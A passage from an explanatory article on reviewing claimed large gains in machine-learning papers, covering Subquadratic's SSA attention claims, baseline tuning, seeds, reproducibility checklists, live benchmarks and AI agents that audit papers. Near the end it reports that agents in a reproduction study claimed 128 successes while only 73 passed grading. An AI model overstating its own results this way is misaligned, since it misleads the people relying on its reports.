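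The design also limits the savings. If one layer in four keeps full attention, the model can cut attention compute at most fourfold, however long the text. With one in 25, the limit is 25-fold, but fewer attention layers may hurt recall. To measure this trade-off, *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) trained models with 3, 6, 12 or 24 linear layers per attention layer, along with purely linear models and a full Transformer, all on the same web text. It tested recall separately from language understanding, which matters because an average over general tasks can hide a loss of recall.

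### SubQ

The company Subquadratic claims much larger savings from an attention method called SSA. In June 2026 it released *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, by Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues, which describes a model that uses SSA. According to the report, they replaced the attention in an existing open-weight model with SSA and trained the model further on long texts. For each token, SSA selects a small set of positions to read based on their content, but the report doesn't explain how it selects them.

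The claimed savings are arithmetically plausible. If every token reads $k$ positions instead of all $n$, attention compute falls by a factor of about $n/k$. The company reports factors of 8 at 128,000 tokens and 64.5 at a million, both of which imply that each token reads about 16,000 positions. The savings are impressive only if SSA selects the right positions, because a model that read only the latest 16,000 tokens would save just as much and would miss everything earlier.

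Subquadratic hired Appen, a data and evaluation company, to test its models. *Benchmarking Subquadratic's latest model & SSA Kernel* (Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh, 2026) covered an earlier model in May. *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test on Long-Context Retrieval* (Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, 2026) covered the new one in June.

| Claim | What Appen reported | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
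| Cost grows in proportion to length | 7.95 times the time for 8 times the text | How the whole model's running time compares with a dense model's |
| 56 times faster at 1 million tokens | 0.381 seconds, against 21.4 for FlashAttention-2 | Speed against a newer dense attention program |
| Finds one fact in 12 million tokens | 49 of 50 correct, using a "nano" variant | Harder tasks at that length |
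| Keeps its general abilities | 89.7% on coding problems, with four attempts each | How the same model does with dense attention |

With 49 of 50 correct, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 89% to nearly 100%. Finding a single fact is also the easiest kind of retrieval. The May model scored between 68% and 96%, depending on the version of the task, on a 128,000-token test that hid several similar facts. It scored 86.2% on a test with eight targets at up to a million tokens.

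The speed comparison used an old baseline. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) describes a program for computing ordinary (dense) attention quickly, which reached 73% of the theoretical peak speed of NVIDIA's A100 chip. Appen ran this program on the newer B200, whose peak is 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). By Appen's operation count, it reached only 19% of that peak. If a better program reached 73% on the B200, dense attention would take about 5.5 seconds and SSA's lead would shrink from 56-fold to about 15-fold. However, SSA used only 17% of the peak, so it may have just as much room to improve.

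FlashAttention-4 was written for the B200 and would have been a fairer baseline. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) compares its own program with FlashAttention-4 on inputs of up to 32,768 tokens and reports an average gain of 7.3%.

Subquadratic's operation counts also need correcting. Ramirez and colleagues give 252 × 10¹⁵ operations for one dense attention layer at a million tokens, while Appen gives 9.1 × 10¹⁵. Subquadratic's own test of a single layer took 54 seconds on an H100. Performing 252 × 10¹⁵ operations in that time would require twice the peak speed of the B200, a newer chip, so the larger figure probably covers about 28 layers. The correction hardly changes the ratio between dense attention and SSA, which is 64.5 in one count and 62.8 in the other.

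The most important missing experiment is a matched comparison of quality. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't given the same long-text training to models with other architectures. The natural baseline would be the original open-weight model, with its dense attention and the same extra training. A full run at a million tokens would take a lot of compute, but at 128,000 tokens dense attention takes only about eight times the attention compute. Without this comparison, nobody can tell how much of the retrieval score comes from SSA and how much from roughly a trillion tokens of further training.

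Subquadratic released a larger-context model, SubQ Savant, to the public on 2 December 2026. The company's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 92.6% on retrieval and aggregation tasks at 4 million tokens but gives no other model's score on them. Savant beat Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 on reasoning over several documents, 84.5 to 82.2, and lost on software engineering, 66.4 to 71.0. The models differ in much more than attention, so neither result isolates the effect of SSA. Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026) puts a sister product one point ahead of two rivals, but this outside test doesn't isolate that effect either. Customers can now measure Savant's accuracy and speed, but only Subquadratic can replace the model's attention with a dense version.

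### The marks of a sound gain

A gain that holds up against a well-tuned baseline and across several seeds is unlikely to come from poor baseline tuning or luck. Reproducing it in a second codebase also rules out dependence on details that the paper doesn't mention. The gain should also disappear when researchers remove the component that supposedly causes it. Negative multipliers pass that test on parity, because limiting the model to positive ones makes the task impossible again on long inputs. SubQ hasn't had the equivalent test.

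Adoption by other teams is also encouraging, but it is weak evidence by itself. Several released model families combine attention and recurrent layers, and *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines four of them: Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-H and Zamba2. Companies have good reason to avoid a design that makes expensive models worse. But they may choose a design because it is cheap to run or because a competitor uses it, and they often change the data and training at the same time. Adoption can also spread errors, as it did when many forecasting projects adopted *Informer*'s code along with its testing bug.

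Developers can also abandon a design after adopting it. Ramirez and colleagues, who have a competing product, report that MiniMax used a hybrid for its M1 model but returned to full attention for M2. MiniMax's hybrids matched full attention on standard benchmarks but did worse on multi-step reasoning at larger scale. The software for running them was also less mature, so a design can lose users for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

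A failed replication at small scale doesn't rule out a real gain either, because a model whose loss falls faster with compute can start out behind. Suppose a new architecture's reducible loss is 10% higher than the baseline's in a small test, but falls with compute at an exponent of 0.09 instead of 0.07. It catches up at about 117 times the test's compute, and at 10,000 times its reducible loss is about 8% lower than the baseline's. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers with little compute could miss such methods.

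An author could use this argument to defend any model that loses, so a claim about large scale needs evidence of a trend, such as results at several sizes in which a tuned baseline's lead steadily shrinks. Scale can also reduce an advantage. The newer optimizers that Wen, Hall and Ma tested lost most of their speed advantage over AdamW in larger models.

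## How to review a claimed large gain

A reviewer usually has a few hours for a paper and can't repeat all its experiments. But many of the faults described so far leave signs in the results table or the code, so it makes sense to start with the quickest checks and rerun an experiment only if the result could change the verdict.

### What the paper shows within minutes

These checks need only the paper and a search for earlier results on the same data.

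| Finding | What to ask the authors for | How strongly it counts |
|---|---|---|
| The gain is far above those in controlled replications | Its cause, and results at several model sizes | A reason to look harder, not evidence of an error |
| An impossible number, such as an MAE above the square root of the MSE | A corrected table and the logs behind it | Little for a minor baseline, a lot if the headline depends on it |
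| No persistence, seasonal or least-squares forecast | Those scores on the same test windows | Decisive if the new model loses to one of them |
| A baseline does worse than in its own paper | A run that matches the published score, or the reason it can't | Strongly, because the size of the gain is unknown until then |
| No tuning budget, or a best setting at the edge of the search range | Trials and ranges for every model, and a wider search for the best baseline | Strongly, since tuning alone has lowered errors by 15% or more |
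| Unequal look-back windows, or copied figures | A rerun of the baseline with the same inputs | Strongly |
| One seed, or only the best seed | The scores of all runs | A lot for a small margin, little for one many times the noise floor |
| Missing datasets, horizons or rivals | A list of everything they tried | It narrows the claim to what the paper shows |
| No ablation of the component in the title | The model retrained without it | The gain may stand, but its explanation doesn't |

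A reviewer with time for only one of these checks should look up the baseline's best published score on the same data and recompute the gain. This takes about five minutes, and it changed CometNet's reported 27% lead over PatchTST on Electricity to an 8% deficit.

### What the code shows within an hour

The quickest way to check unfamiliar code is to find the line that computes the reported error and work backwards. A reviewer should count how many test windows reach that line for each model and, if the code drops the last batch, ask for new scores on every window. Dropping the batch usually changes the error by a few percent, though the change reached 15% for SparseTSF on ETTh2.

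A reviewer can then check which data was used to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. If it was the test set, the reviewer can ask for a rerun with a validation set. Using the test set this way is a serious problem when only the new model benefited. When both models did, as with RTSM and MambaSL, the scores are more doubtful than the ranking.

The worst preprocessing fault is smoothing or decomposing the whole series before the split, which produced a false gain of over 99% in the wind-speed tests by Jiang and colleagues. A result obtained this way is not evidence of a gain until the authors repeat the experiment with past values only. Scaling over the whole series is usually a minor fault. If only one model gets calendar features or series-specific parameters, the comparison needs a matched run. Such a mismatch was enough to reverse TimeMixer's small lead over iTransformer.

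Some authors release no code. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of empirical papers at five leading AI conferences documented open code in 2024, up from 13% in 2014, so asking for it is normal. Missing code makes a result harder to confirm, though it isn't evidence of a fault. In an earlier replication effort that the paper cites, researchers reproduced six of seven papers that shared code and data, and five of 15 that shared only data.

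### The smallest useful rerun

A rerun should use the configuration in the paper that is cheapest to run and still supports the main claim. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that reproduce papers, uses this rule to choose the target for each paper.

For a forecasting paper, one dataset and one horizon are usually enough to check the claim. The claimed gain on that dataset should be close to the paper's median, because the largest gain is the most likely to include luck and a very small one would take too many seeds to detect. Models should also train quickly on the dataset, and its test period should be long. ETTm1 is a good choice, but Exchange is a bad one because persistence is very hard to beat on it.

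The baseline should be the strongest competing model in the paper's table, or a stronger one that the authors left out. The reviewer should tune it with 20 trials on the validation data, varying at least the look-back window and the learning rate. Running 40 trials would add little. The authors have already tuned their own model, so the reviewer can use their settings. If the new model then loses narrowly, the reviewer should run the same search on it before drawing a conclusion. A least-squares forecast is worth adding as a second baseline because it takes almost no time.

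The number of seeds depends on the difference $d$ that the rerun has to detect and on the standard deviation $\sigma$ between seeds. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, each model needs about

$$n\approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

runs. With $\sigma=0.008$, a difference of 0.014 takes about five seeds per model, and half that difference takes about 21. (The formula is slightly optimistic when $n$ is small.) Fix the number in advance, because adding seeds until the difference becomes significant makes a false positive more likely. At ten minutes a run, 20 tuning trials and five seeds for each of two models take five hours on one GPU.

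Few reviewers could afford to train language models with several seeds. Each training run of a 1.2-billion-parameter model took Zhao and colleagues about 16 hours on eight accelerators. Training a baseline and one modification with three seeds each would take 768 accelerator-hours, or about $1,500 at the $2 an hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assume for an H100. A reviewer can instead test the released models on downstream tasks and ask the authors to train the baseline with two more seeds.

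### A worked review

The paper in this example is invented. It reports an MSE of 0.300 for its proposed forecaster on an hourly dataset at horizon 336, 25% lower than PatchTST's 0.400. The test period is as long as ETTh1's, which gives 2,545 test windows.

The reviewer notices that the paper takes the 0.400 from an earlier study with fixed settings, gives no tuning budget and uses only one seed. In the code, the new model gets calendar features that PatchTST never had. The test code also drops the last batch, which at a batch size of 256 leaves out 241 windows. The earlier study scored every window, so this affects only the new model. The reviewer takes a day to rerun the experiment, making one correction at a time.

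| Correction | PatchTST | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (as published) | 0.400 | 0.300 | 25.0% |
| Tune PatchTST | 0.350 | 0.300 | 14.3% |
| Give both models the same inputs | 0.330 | 0.300 | 9.1% |
| Score all test windows | 0.330 | 0.310 | 6.1% |
| Average five seeds of each model | 0.330 | 0.316 | 4.2% |

The figures are consistent. For the new model's error to rise from 0.300 to 0.310, the lost windows need an average error of about 0.41, which is plausible. The paper's single run was also a little lucky, at three quarters of a standard deviation better than average if the standard deviation between seeds is 0.008 for each model.

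The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.008^2}{5}+\frac{0.008^2}{5}}\approx 0.0051,$$

so the remaining difference of 0.014 is about 2.8 standard errors. A t-test gives a p-value of about 0.02 and a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.026, or roughly 1% to 8% of PatchTST's error. The gain is probably real, and it is about a sixth of the claim.

That conclusion applies only to one dataset and one test period, because rerunning with new seeds doesn't show how the result would vary on other data. If the authors had tried eight datasets and reported the best result in the abstract, a Bonferroni correction would raise the p-value to about 0.2.

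The order of the corrections changes how much each one seems to matter. In the table, tuning removes 10.7 percentage points of the gain and equal inputs remove 5.2. Suppose the reviewer had added the calendar features before tuning, and PatchTST's error had fallen only to 0.390 because a poor learning rate kept it from making much use of them. Equal inputs would then remove 1.9 points and tuning would remove 14.0. PatchTST's error ends at 0.330 in either order, so the review should give the final gain and list the faults without ranking them.

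The reviewer should ask the authors to correct the 25% figure in the abstract and redo the whole results table, since the same faults probably affect the results on the other datasets. A 4% gain may still be worth publishing, especially if the model takes little compute to run.

### What authors can fairly answer

Authors can object that the requested checks take too much compute, and they are often right. Tuning ten baselines on eight datasets at four horizons, with 20 trials each, takes 6,400 runs. At ten minutes a run, that is 44 days on one GPU. A reviewer can fairly ask them to tune only the two strongest baselines on a few datasets and mark all other figures as copied. The objection is weaker if they ran hundreds of trials of their own model, because they could have used some of those trials on a baseline. Authors who lack the compute for a check can also make a narrower claim.

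The STAI-X 2026 conference tried a system for handling such limits, which Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) describe in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*. For each table and figure, authors stated the command to run, the expected output and running time, and whether others could reproduce the result fully, partly or not at all. An AI agent then checked the code, and human reviewers decided which problems to raise. A declared limit, such as private data, could excuse authors from a request, but the result still counted as unverified. In one case, the authors estimated that the first stage of an experiment would take six to ten hours. The agent accepted that this was too long to run, but asked for the script for the later analysis, which was missing.

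Narrow requests also save both sides time. One reviewer asked an author which configuration and label files belonged to a demonstration, and said a full rerun was unnecessary. The author replied within six hours, and the reviewer closed the issue within 15 hours of asking.

### Checklists and the forecasting model card

Four of the five leading AI conferences have introduced reproducibility checklists for authors, starting with NeurIPS in 2019. According to *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026), over 75% of submissions in the NeurIPS reproducibility program included reproducibility materials when a checklist prompted for them, and papers with higher checklist scores did better with reviewers. That doesn't show that the checklist improved the papers, since careful authors may satisfy more of its items anyway.

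Coakley and colleagues studied 56,800 papers to see whether documentation improved faster after five conferences introduced a checklist or, at ICLR, an optional statement. They tracked seven kinds of documentation, such as code and data splits. Growth was faster afterwards in 15 of the 35 combinations of conference and documentation type, slightly fewer than expected by chance. Only hardware details improved faster at all five conferences. The test could have missed a modest benefit, because ICML had only two years of data after its checklist and some practices had little room left to grow. For example, 91% of papers used open datasets by 2024.

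Authors also have a reason to answer "yes". *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) describes an earlier study of 10,405 submissions in which papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates, and some authors gave the same answer to every question. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects that a checklist "verifies intention, not execution". Asking for numbers would help. Almost any author can say that they tuned their baselines, but a reviewer can compare the number of trials per model with the logs.

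The forecasting model card that Moretti and colleagues propose is more specific. It has fields for:

- the input window, the treatment of missing values and whether the model can forecast new series
- which parameters all series share and which belong to a single series
- scaling, calendar features and other extra inputs
- the operations used across time and across series, with their computing cost

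A completed card would have shown that TimeMixer has series-specific parameters. But the card has no field for the tuning budget, the seeds or the number of test windows, so it covers only one part of a review. Moretti and colleagues also argue for the card without testing whether cards lead to better comparisons.

### Live benchmarks and speed contests

An independent benchmark runs all models through the same pipeline, but it can have its own faults. For example, TSLib's search was undocumented, and a comparison in BasicTS+ left out PatchTST. A live benchmark also prevents leakage from the test data, because forecasts are due before the outcomes exist. *Impermanent* (2026) does this with software development activity on GitHub.

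*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 17 datasets from 11 domains, including weather, river flow, market prices and earthquakes. A model gets no score for tasks issued before it joined. The paper reports that the rankings differ greatly from those on fixed benchmarks. Leakage in the fixed benchmarks could explain some of the difference, but so could the different data or chance.

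These benchmarks are for pretrained forecasters, which differ in training data and size as well as architecture. A win shows that the complete model forecasts well, but not why. The benchmarks are also slow for some data. One LiveHouse-TS dataset is annual GDP, which adds one value per country each year, so a reviewer with a deadline can use only the faster series.

Speed contests deal with weak baselines by giving rivals a reason to improve them. In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed validation loss as quickly as possible on the same hardware. Each record becomes the next baseline. If a new method wins only because the old record used a poor learning rate, someone else can beat it by rerunning the old method with a better one. Entrants must also submit enough runs to show that they didn't reach the target by luck.

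This is a stronger incentive than any checklist, but it applies to only one task at one scale. A record on a small model is weak evidence about a large one. The advantage of the newer optimizers, for example, shrank as models got larger.

### AI agents that check papers and code

AI tools can find many errors just by reading a paper. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations, in published AI papers. Human experts reviewed 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263 (83%). That figure doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed.

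Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested AI review systems by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93, so it is worth running more than one. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, created by deleting information from the papers. That is a serious weakness when reviewing a claimed large gain, because a missing baseline or an unstated tuning budget is also an omission. Litvak didn't count false alarms.

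Leakage can sometimes be detected from a paper's text too. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), several models flagged a gesture-recognition paper for probably having the same people in its training and test data, but this was a single case.

Agents can also read the code without running it. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' findings with 7,553 problems that users had reported for the code of 1,149 papers. On the ICLR 2026 papers, the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, identified 25% of the reported problems exactly and came close on another 33%, for about $1.26 a run. The paper's false-positive rate of at most 3.5% counts only reports of problems that the developers had already fixed, rather than all wrong findings. The agents did best on visible problems, such as missing files, and worse on code that runs normally but produces a wrong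 number, as code with a dropped test batch or a leak usually does.

Running the code is harder for AI agents. Salunkhe and colleagues gave four agents 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. When code, data and trained weights were available, the best agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41% of the results. It reproduced 27% when it had to train the model. When the agents had to write the code, Muse Spark 1.2 did best with 15%, compared with 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A run cost about $12 on average. The agents claimed 128 successes, but only 73 passed grading. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so the strongest current agents would probably do better.

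With success rates like these, a failed reproduction is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Suppose an agent reproduces 41% of sound results and 5% of unsound ones (the second figure is invented). A success then multiplies the odds that the result is sound by about eight, while a failure divides them by only 1.6. The STAI-X audit covered 133 tables and figures, and 85 of the checks failed, but the agent judged that 68 of those failures gave no reason to ask the authors for anything. Human reviewers approved 20 requests, and all ten teams that received requests updated their code.

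Verdicts also vary between agents and between runs of the same agent. When Dong and colleagues repeated the audit of the same 39 results three times, the agent found that 22, 25 and 21 of them needed action. In the summer of 2026, 1,221 people used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 ICML papers. The first 750 to apply could get $20 of GPU credit each, enough for about ten hours on an H100, according to ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026). Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Later review overturned some of the refutations, including one mentioned by Dong and colleagues in which the agent had compared running times in different units.

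Reproducing a result doesn't show that the comparison was fair. An AI agent that reruns the invented paper's code will get 0.300 again, with the same test windows missing and the same extra inputs. If the conference allows AI tools on confidential submissions, it is more useful to give the agent narrow tasks whose output the reviewer can check: listing each model's inputs, counting the test windows, running the whole procedure on random noise, and tuning the strongest baseline for 20 trials.
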